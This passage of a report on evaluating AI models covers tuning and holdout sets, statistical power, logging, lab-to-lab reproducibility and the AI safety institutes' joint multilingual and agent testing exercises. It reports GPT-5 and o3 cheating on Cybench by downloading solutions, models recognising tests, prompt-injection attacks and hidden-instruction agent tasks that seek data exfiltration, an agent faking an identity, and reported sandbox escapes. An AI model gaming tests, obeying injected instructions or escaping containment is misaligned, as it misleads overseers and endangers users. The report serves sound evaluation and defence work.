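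### Eliciting what the model can do

Adjusting prompts and settings risks producing a score that is too high. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap. For the benchmark of 400 questions, the institutes could proceed like this:

1. They try 4 exploratory questions and read every answer closely. The Network suggests 2 to 5 for this set.
2. They use 296 tuning questions to compare prompts and settings. The suggested share is 70–80% of the benchmark.
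3. They choose the final prompt and settings, then run the remaining 100 evaluation questions and report only that score. The suggested share is 20–30%.

Nobody should look at the evaluation questions during tuning. The institutes also need to record what they tried, what they rejected and why.

Using the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its score inflates the result. Suppose the institutes try ten prompts, each with a true score of 80%. On 100 questions, some will score above 80% by luck and others below, and if the ten results varied independently, the best would average about 86%. On 100 new questions, that prompt would average 80%. The real inflation would usually be smaller because all ten prompts face the same questions, but it would still make the model look better than it is. The usual sign of this inflation is a clear drop from the tuning score to the evaluation score.

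Repeating the test abroad may not reveal that the prompt was tuned on the test questions. A prompt that suits those 100 questions in London will suit them in Ottawa too, so both laboratories could report the same inflated score. A better check is for the second laboratory to add some questions that nobody used for tuning.

Too little elicitation causes the opposite mistake. If the model misunderstands the instructions or refuses a third of the questions, the institutes could wrongly decide that it doesn't need the full evaluation.

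### How many questions are enough

With one attempt per question, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true score and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score.

If the true score is 80% and the test has 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either side. With 400 questions, the margin of error falls to about 4 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

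If the model scores 80% on the 100 evaluation questions, the interval runs from 72% to 88%, so the institutes can't be confident that the model beats the analysts' average of 75%. With the same score on 400 questions, the interval would run from 76% to 84%, and they could be confident, at least if the analysts' average is reliable.

The suggested split is therefore awkward for a small benchmark, since it uses most of the questions for tuning. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploration and tuning sets is usually what matters. Keeping about 100 questions for tuning and 300 for the final score would narrow the interval to about 4.5 points on either side. That would be just enough here, but the smaller tuning set would give the institutes less evidence for choosing a prompt.

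#### Comparing two models

Telling two models apart takes more data. Suppose one has a true score of 80% and the other 85%, and the institutes want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This chance is the test's statistical power. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

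Using the same questions for both models usually reduces this number, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a difference. Suppose the better model alone is right on 10% of questions and the weaker model alone on 5%. About 460 questions would be enough. The reduction disappears if the models' successes are unrelated. Laboratories using this method have to exchange the result for each question, since two overall percentages don't show which questions only one model got right.

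#### Asking the same question several times

Repeated attempts also help, but how much they help depends on the claim. NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), summarised in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range is harder to estimate because the benchmark might contain unusually easy or hard questions.

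Suppose half of the variation in the 100-question example comes from differences between questions and half from the model's inconsistency on the same question. Five attempts per question would reduce the margin for the wider claim from about 8 points to about 6. More attempts could not reduce it below about 5.5, because there would still be only 100 questions. For a claim about those 100 questions alone, five attempts would give a margin of about 2.5 points.

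Two sets of questions with the same average score can differ in how much scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task had more variation between questions and less between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money for more testing would probably gain more by adding new questions to the table task and repeating existing questions in the logic task.

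Researchers at Princeton University go further and argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in a study of 14 frontier models. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, but if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, developers can work around the first agent's weaknesses much more easily. For a joint test, several attempts on at least a sample of the questions seem a sensible minimum, because they show how much of a disagreement between laboratories could be due to chance.

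### Running the test and keeping the logs

The Network advises starting with small runs, because a bug takes far fewer resources to find in 5 answers than in 5,000. The laboratories should use established software such as Inspect where they can. Custom software may suit an unusual test better, but the second country then has to learn it and may copy its errors.

Each version of the test needs its own number. In the system the Network suggests, version 1.0.0 becomes 1.0.1 after a bug fix, 1.1.0 after a small addition and 2.0.0 after a major change in design. If Canada reports a result for version 1.0.0 and the UK reports one for 2.0.0, their scores won't necessarily match.

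The laboratories should keep complete task logs, which record what the tested model received and produced, and complete judge logs, which record how a grading model scored each answer. Without the judge logs, a second laboratory can see that a grade looks odd but can't find out why. The laboratories should also label each log with its purpose, so that nobody later mixes debugging results with final ones.

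A laboratory has to isolate the computers it uses for tests in which a model can run code, both to keep the results accurate and to protect outside systems. PYMNTS refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a public guide to its testing infrastructure, has a section on matching the level of containment to the risk. A partner can use it to build a similar set-up.

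### Finding out what went wrong

A wrong score can look reasonable, so evaluators need to read the logs during the test, especially those of failed attempts and surprising successes. They may find that the model misunderstood the question, used the wrong answer format or quietly refused.

Some models find loopholes in tests. NIST searched old logs from Cybench's hacking challenges and found three instances in which GPT-5 got the answer from the internet and one in which o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and submitted the hidden text from it. Cybench has 40 challenges, so each one that a model solves only by cheating adds 2.5 percentage points to its score.

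Turning off internet access prevents this kind of cheating but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up. If the institutes leave it on, they should search all the logs, since NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. Language models can do much of this reading, with people checking a sample. The institutes' report should describe how they searched, because a laboratory that searches more thoroughly will find more cheating even if the model behaves the same way.

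A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its score. The clearest sign is a comment about the test in the model's reasoning, and the Network advises evaluators to report such comments and discuss how they might affect the result. A second laboratory that uses the same artificial-looking prompts will reproduce the distortion along with the score. More realistic prompts can remove some of the cues that reveal a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that reliably.

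A third possibility is that the laboratory has tested a weakened copy of the model. The Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory set with scores that the developer or others have published. This will catch a model that produces nonsense, but 2 to 5 questions are far too few to catch a moderate loss of ability. A model with a true score of 80% gets five out of five questions right about a third of the time. The tuning set would be better for this comparison.

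### Reporting the result

The Network's members agreed on some principles for reporting before they wrote the full guidance. In the list that UK AISI published in February 2026, they agreed that evaluators should:

- explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test;
- describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities;
- include estimates of uncertainty;
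- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.

They also agreed that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. They couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. Two institutes running the same test can avoid that disagreement by using one fixed template for both reports.

NIST AI 800-2 says more about this stage than the Network's guidance does. According to Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft also recommends limiting claims to what the test supports. The claim "The model can hack company networks" would go well beyond what the institutes' test supports. A better summary would be "With safeguards off, the model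 answered 80% of 100 questions about network break-ins correctly, with a 95% interval of 72% to 88%."

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guidance mostly covers automated tests of what a model can do. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what is outside its scope, including:

- red teaming;
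- agent tests;
- assessments that need expert judgement;
- propensity tests;
- uplift studies;
- building new evaluations;
- interpreting results.

The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, which it defines broadly enough to include an automated check of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It wasn't written for HarmBench, or for a test of whether a model refuses as reliably in French as in English, although much of its advice on settings and logs would still be useful. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, which is a bigger problem for governments. Two institutes could follow every step, get the same score of 80%, and still have no agreed way to decide whether that score means the model is dangerous.

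Some of the missing guidance is on its way. AISI reports that the Network's members will work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. NIST AI 800-2 already covers some agent evaluations. For uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

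Singapore's institute has written a paper on testing whole AI systems. A company's chatbot might combine a model with a search tool, internal documents and a filter, and a test of the model alone could miss a fault in the other parts. The paper covers how to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and choose representative data. It recommends measuring both the result and how the system reached it, and discusses combining rules, language models and people as graders. A realistic test is harder to repeat, because the second laboratory needs the whole system in the same state, including the documents it searches.

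In its paper, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of money, time, access or expertise to first establish who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. The British and Canadian quiz follows this approach. But a light test can miss a dangerous ability, so the institutes should set a low threshold for moving on to the full evaluation. The Network still considers it an open question which steps a laboratory with few resources should put first.

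### What a second laboratory needs

The following list combines the requirements from both documents with the practical needs of a joint test. Canada's institute has written separately about which of these details are too sensitive to publish, but it may be possible to share them privately with a trusted partner.

**Purpose**
- the decision that the test serves, the threshold and the plan for an unclear result
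- the definition of what the test measures and what it leaves out
- the preregistered plan, with the date and any later changes

**Questions**
- every question and reference answer, with the benchmark's version number
- the list of questions in the exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets
- known errors, checks for contamination and the human baseline, including how many people took the test

**Model**
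- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test and any known compression
- the status of the safeguards and any attempts to bypass them
- reasoning effort, temperature, length limits, tools and internet access

**Procedure**
- the full text of all prompts, including the instructions that users don't normally see
- the settings and prompts that the first laboratory tried and rejected
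- the code, its exact version and instructions for installing it
- the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them

**Grading**
- the rubric, the grader's exact version and settings, and the prompt it received
- the human grades used to check it

**Results**
- the score for every attempt at every question
- full task and judge logs, labelled by type of run
- the formula for the margin of error
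- a record of bugs, cheating, refusals and signs of test awareness, and how the laboratory treated each one in the score
- a few sample answers with their correct grades, so that the second laboratory can check its set-up before the full run

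## What happened when national institutes tested models together

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The models tested are now out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The lessons about method are still useful because the institutes documented the mismatched settings, poor translations, lenient graders and broken test environments they ran into. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a fourth exercise and found none published by October 2026.

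| | Pilot | Language and hacking exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025, with a full report on languages in June | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed, two in each part |
| Main question | Do three institutes get the same scores? | Do safeguards hold in other languages, and can a model grade them? | How should institutes test agents? |
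| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for the model, but they mainly wanted to find out whether their methods agreed.

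At first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes got different results when they tested the same model. On GSM8K, all three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore even used the same eight. The US scored the model at 96.4%, the UK at 94.8% and Singapore at 89.9%.

The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from each response and to limits on response length. After debugging, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it might never have found the fault, because the original score looked plausible.

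The institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US spent extra time improving its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Singapore and the UK used basic instructions. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. An official who saw only one of these scores would not know that a different prompt could change it by about nine points.

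Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap. The Network concluded that future tests needed native speakers and examples in each language. It also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise brought in the native speakers. Singapore and Japan led the language part, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe in detail. It worked like this:

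1. The institutes chose 699 prompts in five categories: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. They translated prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Native speakers checked the machine translations. The exercise produced more than 6,000 new translated prompts.
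3. Singapore ran the prompts on both models with Moonshot, its open-source testing software.
4. A third model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and recorded whether it was a refusal.
5. People from the institutes graded the same responses, and their judgement decided the final score.

Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

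#### Small average gaps, large gaps in places

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. For both models, results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result.

The gaps between languages were much larger for jailbreaking, the weakest category in every language, than the averages show. The jailbreaking prompts used prompt injection, in which part of the text is meant to override an earlier instruction, such as one to keep a password secret. In Japan's own run, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korea found 127 cases in which the model's answers differed between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them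 and only in English in 29.

Average scores in French and English differed by only about one percentage point. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. The type of attack mattered even more. The models handled over 90% of attacks that disguised parts of the request, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. The British and Canadian institutes in the earlier example would therefore learn little from a single French score.

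English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. In most languages, safeguards were strongest for intellectual property.

#### When the machine grader missed the harm

The human and machine graders disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement | Institute that graded the responses |
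|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Japan |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Canada |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Australia |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Canada |
| French | 8.3% | France |
| Korean | 6.7% | Korea |

The machine grader's most common mistake was to accept responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained the requirements for the sample and recommended getting legal advice. The machine grader accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to run the test.

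In Japan's detailed results, people found 81 of one model's responses to 400 prompts unacceptable, and the machine grader caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The grader never rejected a response that people accepted, but a laboratory that relied on it would have missed more than half of the unacceptable responses across the two models.

People were inconsistent too. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The graders could also see the machine's verdict and which model had produced the response, and this may have influenced them. Japan recommended hiding this information next time.

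#### Problems with the translations

The models often didn't answer in the language of the question. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. Over 75% of one model's answers to the Telugu prompts were in English. The results still show what a Telugu speaker would receive, but they are much weaker evidence of how safe the model is when it writes in Telugu.

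Canada's graders found that some Telugu responses were acceptable only because they were too hard to read, or too unrelated to the question, to do any harm. A better model might give a dangerous answer to the same prompt.

Small changes in wording could also change the test. The Malay translation of an English prompt about forging handwriting became a request to copy handwriting, which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, asked for T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, which makes them more realistic but also makes it harder to show that they are equivalent across languages.

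Not all languages were tested with the same prompts. Canada used 148 in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, and neither set included prompt injection. This makes the disagreement rates hard to compare, because prompt injection caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested on it. Most results came from a single run. Earlier repeated trial runs had looked consistent, but they covered only a few languages.

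#### The hacking part

The UK led a separate test of whether Mistral Large's hacking ability changed with the language of the prompt. The test used the 40 Cybench challenges and a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts, and the model had ten attempts at each item. Japan and Korea supplied translations.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes this work but gives no scores, so it doesn't answer the question about language. It does report a practical improvement on the pilot. The institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and used the UK's Inspect software to read the logs, which made the review faster.

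### Agents, fraud and leaks

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both sets of tests.

Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, including four from HarmBench, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. There were three types of task:

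- **Malicious requests.** The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- **Hidden instructions.** The user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file tells the agent to send away private data. The agent passes if it doesn't follow the hidden instruction. It fails if it refuses the user's harmless request.
- **Risky but innocent requests.** The user asks the agent to post some messages, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

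The agents failed most of the tasks. These are the pass rates for four of the languages, followed by the results for all nine:

| Language | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Average of all nine | 46% | 23% |
| Range of all nine | 33–57% | 14–35% |

With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The results come from one run per model in each language.

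The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of a faulty tool. Some of these failures lowered their pass rate even though they had done nothing dangerous.

Weak language skills could also make an agent look safer. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. Canada's researchers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, because they saw many more failed tool calls than in English. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their language skills improved, a risk that a government would miss if it read the pass rate as a measure of caution.

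The pass rates were much lower than in the chatbot exercise, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of a pass. The comparison suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but doesn't show how much harder. France recommended reporting each type of task separately, which would make the results much easier to interpret.

#### Two machine graders

Singapore used two machine graders this time and kept their verdicts out of the sheet that human graders filled in. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one machine grader disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages. The other disagreed about 28% of the time, with a range of 23% to 41%.

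The machine graders were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and both machine graders classified the request as harmless. Human and machine grades also differed when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, but the machine graders sometimes marked it as a pass.

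The grading prompt may have been part of the problem. It asked the machine graders to identify the type of each task, which the institutes already knew. France removed this step, added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked, and tried the new version on another model as a proof of concept. The added question could help distinguish a safe agent from a broken one.

#### Simulated tools and real habits

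Some simulated tools didn't behave like the real ones. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a website for sharing code, rejected a common search format that works on the real site. Agents kept using that format and failed.

Models can also detect that an unrealistic test is a simulation. In the English tests, the smaller model seemed to do so in at least five tasks and the larger model in at least two. In one task, an agent invented an identity, used it to apply for an American social security number, and then described the exercise as a simulation that people should use responsibly. It's unclear whether the agent would have refused if the application had seemed real.

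Translating tools also caused problems. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent couldn't find that person. The institutes checked the translations by hand but couldn't test every tool.

### Settings and faulty environments in the hacking tests

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, Model E and Model F. They used Cybench's 40 challenges and 79 from InterCode, an easier set. Each agent normally had ten attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

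| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell until about the fifth attempt |
| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | Slightly lower scores, with no significant effect overall |
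| Prompts | Extra instructions about reasoning | No significant effect overall |

The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of these settings did. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts at InterCode tasks and 10.5% of its attempts at Cybench tasks.

The report contradicts itself about which model got worse as temperature rose. In the detailed analysis it was Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The key findings and UK AISI's summary name Model F instead. The detailed analysis is more convincing, so the labels were probably swapped. The mistake is small, but a laboratory that read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

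Reading the logs helped explain the token results. Doubling the token limit barely helped Model E, even though it had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, because the agent was mostly repeating itself. Model F tended to give up early. A stronger model might use the extra tokens well, so the result doesn't justify a fixed limit for future tests.

Removing a tool was also a weaker test than it sounds, because Python and the command line were still installed on the computer and the agents could often reach one through the other. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the software completely to measure how well an agent adapts.

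Repeated attempts were important because results on the same task often varied. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. The fraud and leak tests had only one run per language, so their results for individual tasks may be similarly unstable.

Flaws in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts.

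A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The faults may not have caused all of those failures, because agents could still solve many of the tasks another way and the search can flag harmless error messages. But the scores probably underestimate what the models could do.

Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved. If a faulty environment repeatedly causes failures, evaluators should consider leaving the task out. They should decide this before they see which model leaving it out would help.

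### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. To study this problem, Adan and colleagues coded what each of the Network's ten members did in the three exercises, which gave them 29 records rather than 30 because the US didn't take part in the agent exercise. They had already studied 12 evaluation projects involving Africa and wanted to know whether the same patterns appeared among mostly rich countries.

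They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, which includes writing tasks and setting the rules for what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs.

In the language exercise, Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten tasks on phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, which gave Kenya some influence over what the Network tested. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

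| Institute | Pilot | Language and hacking exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| UK | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| US | Led and ran models | Gave input on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No recorded role | Led and ran models | Translated and graded |
| Australia | No recorded role | Ran models | Ran models |
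| France | No recorded role | Supplied a benchmark and graded | Wrote tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | No recorded role | Translated and graded | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | No recorded role | Gave input on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No recorded role | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | No recorded role | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated and graded |

In the coding, every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Four other institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and all but Kenya's ran models. Money alone doesn't explain which institutes ran models, because Canada's never did either. The EU AI Office, by contrast, took part in the agent exercise by running hacking tests that others had designed.

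#### How much the records can show

Published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues recorded a role as undocumented when they found no mention of it, but the institute may still have done that work. They also can't tell whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Both may have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis.

The sources sometimes conflict. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader of the agent exercise, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK. Adan and colleagues followed Seah and colleagues and coded Japan as a contributor that ran no models. If the Australian page is right, Japan is an exception to Adan and colleagues' finding that leaders always ran the models. Adan and colleagues also credit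 Canada with Cantonese and Farsi in the language exercise but omit its work on Telugu, although this doesn't change Canada's category.

One of Adan and colleagues' arguments seems weaker than the rest. They point out that the machine graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and connect this with participants' lack of control over infrastructure. But Singapore, which had the most control, contributed the Hindi analysis. In the earlier language exercise, disagreement was highest in Japanese, even though Japan co-led that part. The machine graders' language abilities are a simpler explanation, particularly since one of the graders officially supported only English. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their records what caused the failures.

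Kenya's role in both later exercises has been classified as "extractive collaboration". That label seems harsh for the agent exercise, where Kenya contributed its own tasks and its staff are credited as authors. But nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could have changed the scoring rules or run the test again.

#### What a fairer division would need

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for future exercises and compare them with Kenya's position in the agent exercise:

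- **Design.** Each participant leads at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring. Kenya partly met this condition by writing tasks.
- **Infrastructure.** Each participant gets direct access to models and computing power. The record shows neither for Kenya.
- **Access terms.** Participants have written terms that last for several years and explain how to renew access. The published reports don't mention any for Kenya.
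- **Adequacy.** Tasks reflect local risks, and somebody checks the machine graders in every language. Kenya's tasks covered regional risks, but the graders were unreliable in Kiswahili.
- **Independence.** Participants can publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools they helped build. Kenyan staff were credited as authors, but the record doesn't establish a right to rerun the test.

There is a good case for letting one institute run all the tests, because this keeps the settings consistent, costs less and avoids the confusion that the pilot's three set-ups produced. If ten institutes each choose their own scoring rules, the results may be impossible to compare.

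But the pilot also shows the risk of relying on one institute. Singapore's GSM8K score was more than six points too low, and the three institutes found the error only because each had run the test. Giving more countries the means to run models would help catch such errors and would be fairer to the countries that supply tasks and translations.

An institute doesn't need all the expertise in-house. Australia, which ran models in both later exercises, drew on researchers from five outside groups, including CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, according to Adan and colleagues, but no documented computing power of its own for evaluations.

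A sensible next step would be for Kenya and Singapore to run Kenya's ten fraud tasks separately on the same open model. They could use the same settings, exchange logs and grade the Kiswahili responses without seeing each other's verdicts. Ten tasks are far too few to compare models, but enough to show whether both institutes can run the test and where the instructions are unclear.

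## Checking that results agree across languages, graders and laboratories

Two laboratories can follow the same protocol and still get different scores. Before a third country relies on the test, someone has to find out how large these differences usually are and what causes them. Measurement science has well-tested methods for this in physical testing, and most of them also work for AI.

### Spread within and between laboratories

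ISO 5725 is a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), separates two kinds of agreement:

- Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people test the same item in the same laboratory, with the same method and equipment, within a short time.
- Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different people test the same item with the same method, in different laboratories and with different equipment.

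Laboratories normally report repeatability and reproducibility as standard deviations, so a smaller number means closer agreement. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies similar definitions of these terms to language technology.

Suppose laboratory A runs a test three times on one model and gets scores of 78, 79 and 80. Laboratory B runs the same test on the same model and gets 84, 85 and 86. The reproducibility variance is the variance between laboratories plus the variance within them:

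1. Each laboratory's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the variance within laboratories is 1.
2. The two averages, 79 and 85, have a variance of 18.
3. A little of that is chance, because each average comes from only three runs. Subtracting 1/3 leaves a variance between laboratories of about 17.7.
4. The reproducibility variance is 17.7 + 1 = 18.7, and its square root is about 4.3 points.

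More runs would not reduce the disagreement between laboratories. If each laboratory ran the test 100 times and its average and spread stayed the same, the reproducibility standard deviation would still be about 4.4. If the laboratories had agreed to do an expensive follow-up test on any model that scores above 82, A would always skip it and B would always do it.

ISO also defines the largest difference to expect between two results at the 95% level. It is about 2.8 standard deviations, which is 3 points for two runs in one laboratory and 12 points for one run in each of two laboratories. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) points out that some engineers use "reproducibility" for only the between-laboratory part of the variation, so reports should include the definition used.

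Testing at two laboratories can reveal a disagreement, but two are far too few to estimate reliably how much laboratories vary. If laboratory averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation in this example runs from about 2 points to more than 100. With ten laboratories, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimated standard deviation.

Comparing only two laboratories also can't show which one's results are unusual. Interlaboratory studies often use Mandel's h, which compares each laboratory's average with the overall average, and Mandel's k, which compares the spread of results within each laboratory. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018) used both to look for inconsistent laboratories in tests of porous elastic materials. With only two laboratories, their averages are always equally far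 from the overall average, so h can't identify the unusual one.

Laboratories can agree closely and all be wrong. ISO uses "trueness" to mean how close the long-run average of results is to an accepted reference value. A national laboratory can certify the length of a metal bar, but nobody has a certified value for a model's tendency to help with a break-in. ISO also accepts a consensus value from a collaborative experiment as a reference, and a joint test could supply one. However, if every laboratory uses the same faulty answer key, the consensus will contain the same fault.

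The method needs some care with AI. Part 2 of the series, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), assumes that results are roughly normally distributed and that laboratories already use the measurement method regularly, although it allows preliminary estimates for newer methods. Scores near 0% or 100% don't fit a normal distribution well. For pass-or-fail results, *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) offers a version based on a different distribution.

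There seems to be no published ISO 5725 study of an AI safety test, but the Network's pilot gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between institutes. The three institutes' first scores on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which falls to 0.9 when only Singapore's score is replaced with its corrected one.

### Finding the cause of a gap

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new runs:

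1. **Grading.** Each laboratory grades the other's saved responses. If B's grader gives A's responses 83 instead of 79, grading probably explains about 4 of the 6 points. This check also catches software that extracts the wrong answer from a response.
2. **Inputs.** The laboratories compare the exact text that they sent for every item, including instructions that users don't normally see.
3. **Settings.** They compare reasoning effort, temperature and length limits, and count the responses that stop in the middle of a sentence.
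4. **Model.** They compare versions, dates and providers, then run a few dozen items through the same provider. If the gap disappears, one of them may have tested a compressed or badly configured copy.
5. **Everything else.** A runs B's complete code on its own computers. If A now gets B's score, the cause is somewhere in the code.

When two laboratories get different results, they should change one thing at a time, or they won't know which change removed the difference. Swapping graders is also worthwhile even when the totals match, because a strict grader in one laboratory can cancel out a weaker prompt in the other, and the two errors may not cancel out for the next model.

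### Agreement between graders

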